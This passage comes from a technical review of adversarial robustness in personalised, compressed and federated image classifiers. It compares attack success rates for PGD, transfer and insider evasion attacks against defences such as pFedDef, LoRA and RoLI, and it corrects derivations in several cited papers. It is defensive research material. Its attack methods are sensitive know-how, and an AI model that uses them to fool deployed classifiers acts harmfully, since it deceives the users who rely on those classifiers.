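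Adversarial training of the server model cut the query attack's success rate from 100% to 64% of images when the attacker had the eight-bit copy, and the attack needed about 1,475 queries on average. Benign accuracy fell from 91% to 80%. The relative fooling rate stayed at 1.00, but it only compares the transfer attack with a white-box attack on the same server model. If adversarial training makes the white-box attack less effective, a transfer attack with the same relative rate is less effective too.

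### Whether compression itself weakens a model

A compressed copy can make the server model easier to attack even when the copy is no easier to fool than the original. In a side comparison, Hong and colleagues attacked the original ResNet-50 and its compressed copies directly on CIFAR-10. FGSM cut accuracy by 61 percentage points on the original, 60 on the eight-bit copy and 61 on the pruned one. PGD cut it by 92, 92 and 91 points, leaving all three models with almost no accuracy.

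The FGSM figures suggest that moderate compression makes little difference. The PGD figures are less informative because at ε = 8/255 the attack defeats every network that has not had adversarial training, so a difference could appear only at a smaller radius. The comparison also covers only eight-bit weights and about 50% pruning. Its results can't be extrapolated to the four-bit compression that large models need on phones, where rounding changes the weights much more.

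### From one client to another

In federated learning, an attacker can join as a client, train honestly, and later use the resulting model to compute inputs that fool other clients. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, call this an internal evasion attack. Because the attacker trains honestly, the server has no suspicious update to detect. With plain federated averaging, all clients receive the same model, so the attacker's copy is enough for a white-box attack on every other client.

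Personalisation takes some of that knowledge away. Kim and colleagues used FedEM, a method that treats each client's data as a blend of a few hidden distributions, three in these experiments. The clients jointly train one model for each distribution, and client c combines them in its own proportions:

h_c = π_c1 h₁ + π_c2 h₂ + π_c3 h₃

pFedDef adds adversarial training to this. Each client normally replaces half of its training examples with adversarial versions. If some devices lack the computing power for this, stronger devices replace more than half of theirs. A simple search assigns the extra work so that each of the three hidden distributions has close to the intended share of adversarial examples. This made the most difference when few devices had spare computing power.

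The main experiments split each dataset unevenly among 40 clients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. In these tests, the outsider attacks with a separate model trained by federated averaging.

| Training method | Benign | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
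| One shared model, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| pFedDef | 66% | 48% | 62% |

Clients that train alone lose little accuracy under attack, but their models are wrong most of the time even without one. FedEM is much more accurate than training alone, but it is a weak defence by itself because an insider still reduces its accuracy to 13%. Adversarial training of one shared model protects well against outsiders, but far less well against an insider who has that model's weights. On a set of fake-news articles, insiders cut the adversarially trained shared model's accuracy to 0%, while pFedDef kept 52% accuracy.

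Kim and colleagues report a relative gain of at least 60% in accuracy against insiders. On CIFAR-10, that gain was a rise from 30% to 48%, but benign accuracy fell by 14 points and accuracy against outsiders fell by 15. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, accuracy against insiders rose from 18% to 35% with no loss of benign accuracy, though accuracy against outsiders fell from 69% to 61%.

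The test probably makes personalised models look somewhat weaker than they are. Kim and colleagues measured benign accuracy on the victim's data but altered images from the attacker's data. When data differs between users, a personalised model may misclassify some of the attacker's images even before they are altered. The perturbations were also large, with a limit of about 21 steps per value on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly.

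Besides hardening each client's model, adversarial training seems to reduce the weaknesses that the models share. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between clients' decision boundaries, with a larger value meaning less similar models. In the directions that adversarial examples take, the average distance rose from 4.5 with FedEM to 32.7 with pFedDef. In ordinary directions it rose only from 6.8 to 8.8, so the models still agreed fairly well on normal inputs.

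Two findings complicate the case for pFedDef. Every FedEM client receives all three component models, so an insider lacks only the victim's mixing proportions. Attackers who pooled perturbations from several clients fooled FedEM more often, although pFedDef remained robust. An insider could mount a stronger attack than pooling by optimising one perturbation against many possible mixtures at once. The second finding is that a simpler method gave similar robustness against insiders. Kim and colleagues trained one shared model adversarially, then let each client tune it on local data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from clients having different weights, whichever method produces them.

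### A bound based on the clients' data

If differences between clients' weights protect them from one another, it would help to know in advance how large those differences will be. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) try to derive this from the clients' data. They study FedProx and measure transfer by the difference between the attacker's loss and the victim's loss on the same adversarial example x′. If the difference is small, an example that fools the attacker's model should also fool the victim's.

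The first step assumes that the loss can't change faster than some constant ι times the change in the weights:

| L(w_A, x′, y) − L(w_V, x′, y) | ≤ ι · ‖ w_A − w_V ‖

Here w_A and w_V are the attacker's and the victim's weights. The next step limits the distance between them. Both clients start a round from the same shared weights, so the distance d is zero at first. It can then grow for two reasons. The clients see different proportions of each class, and once their weights differ, so do their gradients. For each local training step this gives

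new d ≤ b · d + η · G · D

where η is the step size, G is the largest gradient along the way, and D is the difference between the clients' class mixes. The factor b equals 1 − ημ + ηγ, in which μ is the strength of FedProx's pull towards the shared weights and γ limits how fast gradients change with the weights. After m steps the two results combine into

loss difference ≤ ι · η · G · D · (1 + b + b² + … + b^(m−1))

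The theorem as printed needs two corrections to reach this form. It has a plus sign before the last sum where the proof multiplies. It also adds up the signed differences between class shares, which always sum to zero. If the attacker's data is 70% cats and 30% dogs and the victim's is 40% cats and 60% dogs, the signed differences are −0.3 and +0.3. The sum of the absolute differences is 0.6, and Xiong and colleagues use that measure in their experiments.

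Even after these repairs, the bound can't certify that any client is safe. It is an upper limit on the loss difference, so it shows that clients with similar data end up with similar losses, but not that clients with different data end up with different ones. It also loosens quickly as the number of steps grows. With b = 1.02, the sum in brackets is about 11 after 10 steps and 312 after 100.

The bound also assumes that pictures of a given class look alike on every device. If two drivers film the same mix of road signs, one in snow and the other in sunshine, D is zero and the bound implies identical models, although the training images differ greatly. The bound covers only a single round in which both clients start with the same weights. It does not apply to a personal classifier that the server never averages, because the two clients' classifier weights may already differ when the round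 begins.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, moderately supported the idea. The rank correlation between D and the loss difference was a little over 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other. Kim and colleagues' results only partly fit the idea. As clients' data became more alike, FedEM did become less robust against insiders, but pFedDef became more robust.

Differences between clients' data gave almost no practical protection to models without adversarial training. Under attacks with ε = 8/255, these models' accuracy fell below 1% whether the clients' data were similar or not. With adversarial training, results were worse when the data differed. Under one attack, a VGG11 network on CIFAR-10 kept about 82% accuracy when clients had similar data and 48% when they didn't, while accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 94% to 86%. Differences in the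 data probably make adversarial training less effective, and that loss outweighs any protection they give. Xiong and colleagues' defence, which adds a learned filter on the input image, raised the 48% to 53%.

### Federated and centrally trained models

An app may encrypt the shared model so that participants never see it. Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, therefore assumed that an attacker among the participants has only training data. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients and trained a substitute model on data from some of them. When the substitute used data from 5% of the clients, about 70% of the examples that fooled it also fooled the federated model. This share rose to about 80% with data from 7% of the clients.

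Li and colleagues nevertheless concluded that federated models resist attack better than centrally trained ones of equal accuracy. In their tests, 72% of the adversarial examples computed on a centrally trained ResNet-50 fooled a federated model, while 91% fooled another centrally trained one. But the advantage disappears when the attacker can train a model in the same way as the victim, since 99.8% of the examples computed on one federated model fooled another.

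Li and colleagues stopped training early to compare the federated and central networks at equal accuracy, and this affected the result. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the federated network then had 36% robust accuracy under a white-box attack, compared with 23% for the central one. When both trained to the end, the central network had 46% and the federated one 39%, and the central network also had higher benign accuracy. On a larger set of ImageNet photographs, the federated network was ahead in both comparisons, so early stopping doesn't fully explain its advantage.

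Each of these federated networks was a single shared model. Kim and colleagues tested personalised models, but compared them with shared and purely local models, not with one trained centrally on everyone's data. So neither study shows whether a personalised model exposes a user more than a central model of the same accuracy would.

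## What ordinary fine-tuning does to robustness

A related model helps an attacker, but fine-tuning might also make the personalised model itself easier to fool, whoever attacks it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only unaltered examples, so its loss gives no reward for resisting an attack. What happens to robustness then depends on which patterns in the data the model comes to rely on. (Fine-tuning can also weaken a language model's trained refusals, which is a different failure.)

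### Predictive but fragile features

A feature is any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label. Some features, such as the outline of a dog's ears, survive small changes to the image. A faint texture in the fur may predict the breed just as well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with an invisible change. Researchers call such patterns non-robust features. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the idea to Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that accuracy and robustness can conflict for some kinds of data, and to Ilyas and colleagues, who attributed the conflict to features that are predictive but sensitive to small perturbations.

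A small example shows why training for accuracy favours fragile features. Suppose the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label in 95% of inputs. Another 1,000 weak features each have a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it rather than on the strong feature.

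If an attacker moves every feature by 0.2, the average of the weak features shifts from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, and the classifier that uses this average is right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is still close to +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task may make it rely more on weak features. A model can use many strong features to tell birds from cars, but it needs fine detail to tell 200 species of bird apart, and fine detail is easier to disturb.

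### Robustness during fine-tuning

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, a different group from Li, Gao and Wang, tested this idea by attacking models repeatedly while they were still training. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), they started from a ViT-B that had learned from ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in 21,843 classes. They produced 231 fine-tuned models with seven methods:

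- Full fine-tuning changes every weight.
- Linear probing trains only the classifier.
- BitFit trains only the biases, the constant offsets that each layer adds to its outputs.
- LoRA adds low-rank corrections, in this case to four matrices in each attention layer.
- Adapter inserts small trainable layers between the existing ones.
- Compacter does the same but builds the inserted layers from smaller matrices, which leaves fewer weights to train.
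- (IA)³ learns factors that scale the backbone's intermediate results up or down.

The attack was PGD with ε = 1/255 and 15 steps of size ε/4. Li and colleagues measured benign and robust accuracy every 50 weight updates for the first 700 updates of training. They measured much less often after that, so the shape of the decline is less certain than the position of the peak.

On Caltech256, a set of 30,607 photographs in 256 classes, benign accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell steadily to about 10%. By the end of training, changing each colour value by at most one level overturned roughly eight out of nine correct answers. BitFit, LoRA, Adapter and full fine-tuning all followed this pattern, though robust accuracy declined slightly more gradually with LoRA and Adapter.

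The early rise in robust accuracy was bound to happen. Robust accuracy can't exceed benign accuracy, which starts near zero because the new classifier's weights are random. The later fall is the important finding, because it came after the model had learned most of the task.

Li and colleagues attribute the fall in robustness to fragile features that the model picks up as it fits the new data more closely. The curves are consistent with this, but they did not measure the features, and a network that became more sensitive to all kinds of input changes could produce the same curves. They also point out that fragility depends on the task, since a pattern that is easy to disturb in the pre-training task may be safe when the attack targets the new one. Attacking the model with images from both tasks might separate the two kinds of fragility, which they leave for future work.

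Ban and Dong's results on STL10, where longer fine-tuning made a transfer attack more effective, point the same way.

The size of the decline depended on the task. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while the model gained its last two points of benign accuracy. On Caltech256, CUB-200 (bird photographs) and Stanford Dogs (120 breeds), it dropped sharply as the model gained its last ten points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' familiarity and difficulty, since ImageNet-21k already covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes, whereas bird species differ only in details.

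Although robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was stable, it was lower than on Caltech256 throughout the comparison of methods below. This may be partly because the small CIFAR images have to be enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224. A further test used Places365, which has about 1.8 million photographs of scenes, but benign accuracy reached only about 50% and robust accuracy about 5%, too low to show how larger datasets affect robustness.

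### Which method gives the best compromise

Li and colleagues compared the methods by plotting each checkpoint's benign accuracy against its robust accuracy, where a checkpoint is the state of a model at one moment in training. They then calculated the area under the Pareto frontier, which is made up of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures.

Suppose one method has three checkpoints on its frontier. The first has 25% robust and 80% benign accuracy, the second 18% and 86%, and the third 10% and 90%. Joining these points and extending the ends straight to the axes encloses an area of about 0.22. A method that reached 100% on both measures would score 1. The measured areas were:

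| Dataset | BitFit | Compacter | LoRA | Adapter | (IA)³ | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Caltech256 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| CUB-200 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

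BitFit has the largest area on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 81.5% and 75% above the average of the seven methods. Compacter has the largest area on Caltech256 (24% above average), CUB-200 (34.6%) and Stanford Dogs (57.5%). These percentages are calculated from the areas in the table. The paper's text swaps the two CIFAR figures, and also the Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs figures, so its abstract reports Compacter's 57.5% lead for Caltech256 instead of Stanford Dogs.

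Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit's small adjustments suit simple tasks, while complex tasks benefit from changes in or around the attention layers. The evidence for the claim about complex tasks is weak. Compacter leads BitFit by 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, and the table doesn't show how much results vary between repeated runs. LoRA and Adapter also make changes in or around the attention layers, yet they have the two smallest areas on Caltech256, below both linear probing and full fine-tuning. BitFit comes first or second on every dataset, so it looks like the safest choice if robustness matters and the task isn't known in advance.

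The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, is a possible confounder. Li and colleagues tuned it separately for each method, and on CIFAR-10 the rate they list for LoRA is 50 times the one for BitFit. Separate tuning is a reasonable way to get good accuracy from each method, but it means that differences in the table may come from the method, the learning rate or both.

The areas also reflect the best moment in training more than the finished model. If the area is measured from zero on both axes, it can't be larger than the highest robust accuracy at any checkpoint. In that case, Compacter's area of 0.34 on Caltech256 implies a peak of at least 34%, and BitFit must also have peaked well above the roughly 25% given in the general description. A user gets this robustness only if training stops near the peak.

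In a separate test on finished models, Li and colleagues varied LoRA's rank from 1 to 20, the size of the Adapter layers and the part of the network they updated. Robust accuracy was low in every case, varied little and had no consistent relation to the number of trained weights.

### Why unfamiliar images are a different problem

A personalised model also has to stay accurate when its inputs change for ordinary reasons, such as a new camera or a different season. Researchers call this out-of-distribution robustness. Li and colleagues measured it on DomainNet, which contains the same kinds of objects in six styles, including photographs, sketches and clip art. They fine-tuned a model on one style and tested it on the other five.

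Out-of-distribution robustness rose with benign accuracy, then levelled off and fell only slightly after training had converged. An attacker searches for the patterns that the model relies on and disturbs them. A change from photographs to sketches alters the image much more but doesn't target the model's weakest features, so a model can do well if its features carry over between styles.

The ranking of methods changed too. Full fine-tuning had the highest out-of-distribution robustness, with an average peak of 73%, and linear probing had the lowest, with 61%. The other methods were close together. Against adversarial examples, full fine-tuning was below average on all five datasets. A developer who tests a personalised model only on new cameras and lighting could therefore choose a method that does comparatively badly under attack, and would also miss the decline that continued training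 causes.

Models fine-tuned on photographs did worse on the other styles (64%) than models fine-tuned on infographics (73%) or quick drawings (72%). This comparison is slightly unfair to the models fine-tuned on photographs, because only the other models had photographs among their test images, and the base model handled photographs best.

### A flaw in the theoretical explanation

Li and colleagues also offer a simple linear model to explain why the number of trained weights should affect robustness. It uses d weak features like those in the earlier example, each with a variance of 1 and an average of η times the label. Here η measures how well one feature predicts the label. The pre-trained classifier gives every feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. The answer is the sign of

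(1/d) · (sum of all d features) + (1/d) · (sum of the k adjusted features)

When the label is +1, this score has an average of η(d + k)/d. For 99% accuracy, the average must be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero. Li and colleagues give the variance as (d + k)/d², which leads to

η ≥ 2.33 / √(d + k)

The bound falls as k grows, reaching 2.33/√(2d) in full fine-tuning, where k = d. The paper infers that training more weights lets a model reach the same accuracy with weaker features, which makes it more vulnerable.

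The variance is wrong, according to this reference's own check of the derivation. It treats the two sums as independent, although the k adjusted features appear in both. Each of those features has a total weight of 2/d and contributes 4/d² to the variance, while each of the other d − k contributes 1/d². The total is (4k + d − k)/d² = (d + 3k)/d², and the bound becomes

η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

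With k = d, the corrected bound is 2.33 · 2√d / 2d = 2.33/√d, the same as without fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning in this model doubles every weight, which doubles the score without changing its sign. For 10,000 features, the bound starts at 0.0233 and rises to about 0.0247 when a third of the weights have changed. When all the weights have changed, it returns to 0.0233, whereas the published formula gives 0.0165.

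The corrected model therefore gives no reason to expect full fine-tuning to be more fragile than a small adapter. The bound still falls as d grows, so it still supports the argument that a classifier can rely on weaker features when a task has many weak ones. But η is a property of the data, which training doesn't change, so neither version of the formula explains why robustness declines during fine-tuning.

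The measurements don't depend on the derivation. The test of LoRA ranks fits the corrected derivation better than the original, since training more weights had no consistent effect.

### Fine-tuning with 1,000 images

The datasets in these experiments are large for a single user. In *Understanding Robustness of Parameter-Efficient Tuning for Image Classification*, Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2024) used only 1,000 training images for each of 19 tasks, again with a ViT-B from ImageNet-21k. They attacked the finished models with five steps of PGD at ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

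Besides linear probing, LoRA and Adapter, they tested AdaptFormer, which places its extra layers alongside the existing ones, and visual prompt tuning, which adds trained vectors to the sequence of image patches. The table gives averages over the 19 tasks.

| Method | Benign accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 56.3% | 23.0% | 33.3 | 41% |
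| Visual prompt tuning | 59.5% | 25.3% | 34.2 | 43% |
| Adapter | 67.4% | 31.3% | 36.1 | 46% |
| AdaptFormer | 68.7% | 31.0% | 37.7 | 45% |
| LoRA | 67.7% | 32.0% | 35.7 | 47% |

Linear probing finished with the lowest robust accuracy and kept the smallest share of its benign accuracy, so a user would be better off with LoRA whether or not the model is attacked. Ruan and colleagues call linear probing the most robust method because it lost the fewest points, but it also had the fewest to lose.

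Raising LoRA's rank from 4 to 64 increased robust accuracy from 30.8% to 33.6% and lowered benign accuracy from 68.1% to 65.6%, though both dipped at rank 16. This is further evidence that training more weights doesn't always make a model more fragile.

An attacker who doesn't know the fine-tuning method is at some disadvantage. When Ruan and colleagues attacked the LoRA models with adversarial examples computed on models tuned by the other methods, the LoRA models' accuracy was 48% to 53%. It was 32% when the examples were computed on the LoRA models themselves. The other models had the same base, so even an attacker who used the wrong method fooled the target on many images.

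The study has no mid-training checkpoints, so it can't show whether robust accuracy peaks early with so little data. It also leaves out BitFit and Compacter, which had the largest areas in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

### Other evaluations and training settings

A newer evaluation covers smaller networks that are closer to what phones run, but its numbers are not reliable. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) fine-tuned ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, with 60 passes over each dataset. It then applied FGSM, PGD and random noise with ε between 0.001 and 0.5, and reported the lowest and highest accuracy for each attack.

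ResNet-50 had 92.4% benign accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 23.2–49.4% under PGD and 40.3–51.2% under random noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest noise setting changes them by about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Such noise should hardly affect accuracy, yet even the best result under noise is 41 points below the benign figure.

The results for large changes are also odd. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any image completely grey, which should reduce accuracy on MNIST's ten digits to about 10%. Yet MobileNetV2's lowest accuracy under PGD was 69.6%. For DenseNet-121, the results for random noise and FGSM are identical to two decimal places on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

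An error in the evaluation, perhaps in how the code scaled the pixel values, seems more likely than a real effect. John and Behmanush conclude that the most robust network depends on the dataset, which may be true, but these numbers can't support it. They also didn't track robustness during fine-tuning, so even correct numbers would not show how the training had changed it.

The learning rate has been studied more carefully, though only in networks trained from scratch. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at different rates. They attacked these networks with ε = 8/255, using either adversarial examples made on ten independently trained stand-in models or up to 500 queries per image.

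| Learning rate | Benign accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

A lower learning rate made models more robust to transferred adversarial examples but less robust to query-based attacks. Zimmer and Karame explain that low learning rates produce less smooth models, meaning that the loss changes less gradually as the input changes. Adversarial examples made on a smooth stand-in model transfer to these models less often, but an attacker who can query them can fool them with a smaller change to the input. On a phone, a lower rate might therefore protect against an outsider with a doctored photo while making attacks easier for the phone's owner, who can query the model.

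This may not carry over to personalisation, because the stand-in models shared no starting weights with the target. Careful tuning of the training settings also gave much less robustness than adversarial training. The best single network from the search had 87% accuracy on benign inputs, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks, while adversarially trained networks had 86%, 69% and 68%.

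### What this means for one user's data

On Caltech256, stopping near the peak would have left robust accuracy at about 25% instead of 10%, but lowered benign accuracy by up to about ten points. Early stopping can reduce the damage from fine-tuning, but it can't make an undefended model robust, which is the aim of adversarial fine-tuning.

It is also hard to tell when to stop training on a small dataset. Suppose a user has 200 labelled photographs and the device trains on 32 at a time. Step 400 would come after 64 passes over the photographs, while the peaks that Li and colleagues observed came within the first three passes. Three passes would take only about 19 steps, perhaps too few to train a new classifier. The device therefore can't rely on either the step count or the number of passes to decide when to stop.

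The device could instead attack its own model during training and keep the best checkpoint. With 50 photographs set aside, each check with 15-step PGD needs 750 gradient computations, about as many as 23 training steps. That is manageable, but the measurement is imprecise. If true robust accuracy is 25%, an estimate from 50 photographs will often be off by as much as 12 points. The device might notice a fall from 25% to 10%, but it couldn't detect the difference in robustness between BitFit and Compacter. A developer could use simulated users to choose a stopping rule beforehand, although none of these studies tested such a rule.

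Fine-tuning on more data may not help much against an attacker who has the public base model. In *TransferBreaker* (2026), increasing the fine-tuning data for two speech-recognition models from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the word error rate under such an attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

Training only the classifier is hard to recommend, because it had the smallest area on three of the five datasets in the larger study and the lowest robust accuracy with 1,000 images per task. BitFit and LoRA are more promising, but no experiment here compares them on a few hundred images.

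One user's photographs also differ from these benchmarks in ways that could raise or lower robustness. A user who wants to sort pictures into familiar categories may lose little robustness, as on CIFAR-10, while one who wants to tell two similar dogs apart may need the fine details that an attacker can disturb. A phone would probably also fine-tune its model repeatedly as new pictures arrive, whereas every model in these experiments was fine-tuned once on a fixed dataset.

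## Adversarial fine-tuning on a single device

A device can make a personalised model harder to fool by fine-tuning it on adversarial examples made from its owner's data. The device needs only labelled data and enough computing power to keep attacking the model while it trains, without a server or other users.

### Computing time and memory

An ordinary training step runs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradients. PGD recomputes the gradient after every small change to the input, so an attack with K steps adds K more of each pass per batch. Ten attack steps therefore make training take about eleven times as long.

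The factor by which adversarial training increases compute depends on how many weights the device trains. A backward pass computes gradients for the layers' outputs and for the weights, and each set takes roughly as much compute as a forward pass. The attack needs only the gradients for the outputs. Counting each part as one unit, an ordinary step of full fine-tuning takes 3 units and an attack step takes 2. With seven attack steps, a batch takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17 units, or 5.7 times as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. If the device trains only the classifier, an ordinary step takes little more compute than the forward pass, so the same attack raises the total from about 1 unit to about 15.

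Measured times are close to these estimates. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a Swin transformer, another type of vision transformer, on Caltech256 using a data-centre GPU. Seven-step PGD increased the time for full fine-tuning from 2.26 to 13.50 hours (6.0 times as long) and the time for training the classifier alone from 0.71 to 11.98 hours (16.9 times as long). Training fewer weights therefore saves little time once the device has to generate adversarial examples, because generating them takes most of the computation.

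Ten attack steps need about as much memory as one, because the steps run one after another and the device can discard the intermediate results of each before it starts the next. Most of the memory holds activations, the layer outputs that the device keeps until the backward pass has used them. Their size grows with the number of images in a batch, so a device that is short of memory can use smaller batches.

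### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoRA-FA

Qi and colleagues compared three ways of adversarially training pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10, using the TRADES loss. They trained ResNet18 and the small ViT-T for 50 epochs, and ViT-B and the larger ViT-L for 100.

| Network | Method | Robust accuracy | Benign accuracy | Trained weights (millions) | Seconds per pass | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
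| ResNet18 | Full | 54.36% | 62.05% | 11.16 | 380 | 1.25 |
| ResNet18 | LoRA | 48.22% | 59.35% | 0.51 | 310 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | LoRA-FA | 46.73% | 60.04% | 0.26 | 300 | 0.49 |
| ViT-T | Full | 53.28% | 60.14% | 7.37 | 1,130 | 1.04 |
| ViT-T | LoRA | 58.72% | 63.27% | 1.95 | 840 | 0.89 |
| ViT-T | LoRA-FA | 57.28% | 63.38% | 0.98 | 750 | 0.45 |
| ViT-B | Full | 59.02% | 64.37% | 84.84 | 1,900 | 4.86 |
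| ViT-B | LoRA | 61.14% | 69.73% | 2.06 | 1,600 | 3.14 |
| ViT-B | LoRA-FA | 62.10% | 69.43% | 1.04 | 1,460 | 1.57 |
| ViT-L | Full | 62.18% | 70.66% | 292.14 | 6,380 | 11.43 |
| ViT-L | LoRA | 64.69% | 75.91% | 2.29 | 4,900 | 6.63 |
| ViT-L | LoRA-FA | 62.98% | 75.94% | 1.15 | 4,390 | 3.32 |

On all three vision transformers, both kinds of adapter gave higher robust and benign accuracy than full fine-tuning. On ViT-B, LoRA-FA beat full fine-tuning by 3.1 points of robust accuracy and 5.1 points of benign accuracy while training about 1% as many weights. It beat ordinary LoRA on that network by only one point of robust accuracy, and LoRA did better on the other three networks, so the two differ little in accuracy.

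ResNet18 is the exception, with full fine-tuning 7.6 points ahead of LoRA-FA in robust accuracy. This may be because an adapter limits how far training can move the model from its pre-trained features, which helps if those features are already good but hurts if the backbone has to change a lot to resist attacks. Network size can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-T is smaller and still did better with an adapter. But ViT-T's LoRA adapter has 26% as many weights as the full network, compared with 5% for ResNet18's. The ResNet18 adapter may have been too small, or low-rank corrections may suit convolutional networks less well. Repeating the test on ResNet18 with a higher rank would help separate these explanations.

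LoRA trained only 2.4% of ViT-B's weights but used 65% as much memory as full fine-tuning. At 32 bits per number, the frozen weights take about 0.34 GB and the adapter and its training state about 0.03 GB, so most of the 3.14 GB LoRA used must be activations. LoRA-FA also reduces activation memory because it trains only B, so the device stores the few numbers that A produces for each image patch instead of the 768 inputs needed to train A.

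The memory figures for LoRA-FA may be estimates instead of measurements. For all four networks they are half the LoRA figures, apart from rounding, even though the frozen weights (about 1.2 GB for ViT-L) take the same space under both methods.

Training time is less of an obstacle for one user than the table suggests. LoRA-FA on ViT-B took 1,460 seconds for each pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. At that speed, 200 photographs would take about 6 seconds per pass, or ten minutes for 100 passes. A phone fifty times slower would need about eight hours, so it could train overnight while charging.

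### Starting from a robust base

The ViT-B models in this comparison had only 64–70% benign accuracy on CIFAR-10, where ordinary fine-tuning usually exceeds 95%. One way to lose less accuracy is to start from an adversarially trained model. The developer can do the computationally intensive training once, with far more data and computing power than any phone has.

In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) adversarially fine-tuned ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ViT-B and Swin, both pre-trained on ImageNet, using seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. With the ordinary base, every parameter-efficient method stayed below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256, and training only the classifier gave less than 5%. CLIP, trained on a much larger collection of images and captions, did no better as a base. The adversarially trained base was better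 with every fine-tuning method they tried.

Full fine-tuning was the best method when the base model was not robust. Qi and colleagues, however, found LoRA ahead on every vision transformer, apparently also starting from ordinary pre-trained weights. The two experiments used different training losses and probably different adapters. LoRA's advantage is therefore uncertain on an ordinary base model, but the evidence for it is stronger on a robust one.

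The classifier's starting weights matter too. A classifier for the user's labels normally starts with random weights, and its first gradients can damage robust features in the backbone before it has learned anything useful. Robust linear initialisation (RoLI), the method that Hua and colleagues propose, avoids this by training in two stages:

1. Load the robust backbone, freeze it and train only the classifier on adversarial examples.
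2. Keep that classifier as the starting point, then fine-tune the whole network or an adapter on adversarial examples. New adapter layers start with zero output, so they don't disturb the features at first.

Both stages minimise the usual adversarial training loss and differ only in which weights they train.

The table gives averages for Swin over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, under ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255.

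| Method | Benign, random classifier | Robust, random classifier | Benign, RoLI | Robust, RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.3% | 40.0% | 84.0% | 46.3% |
| Adapter | 77.9% | 42.4% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| LoRA | 77.7% | 42.2% | 81.4% | 44.4% |
| BitFit | 79.1% | 43.7% | 81.1% | 44.2% |

About two-thirds of the robust gain for full fine-tuning comes from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. Training only the classifier gave 45.5% on that dataset, with the same benign accuracy as RoLI, so RoLI's second stage added almost nothing there. Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet pictures, so the base model had already learned to recognise these breeds.

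On CUB-200, a dataset of bird images, RoLI lowered robust accuracy for Adapter, LoRA and BitFit by 1.5 to 4.2 points. RoLI seems to work best when the backbone's existing features already suit the user's task. A device could check this with little computation, and without any attack, by training a classifier on the frozen backbone and comparing its benign accuracy with that of full fine-tuning, both done non-adversarially. Hua and colleagues found that, across 51 models, the relative difference in benign accuracy between these two methods had a correlation of 0.90 with the relative difference in robust accuracy when both were trained adversarially.

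The PGD figures also overstate robustness. On Stanford Dogs, the fully fine-tuned RoLI model's accuracy was 45.6% under PGD but 30.9% at the same ε under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. LoRA with RoLI was only about one point better under PGD, at 46.8%, but more than seven points better under AutoAttack, at 38.4%.

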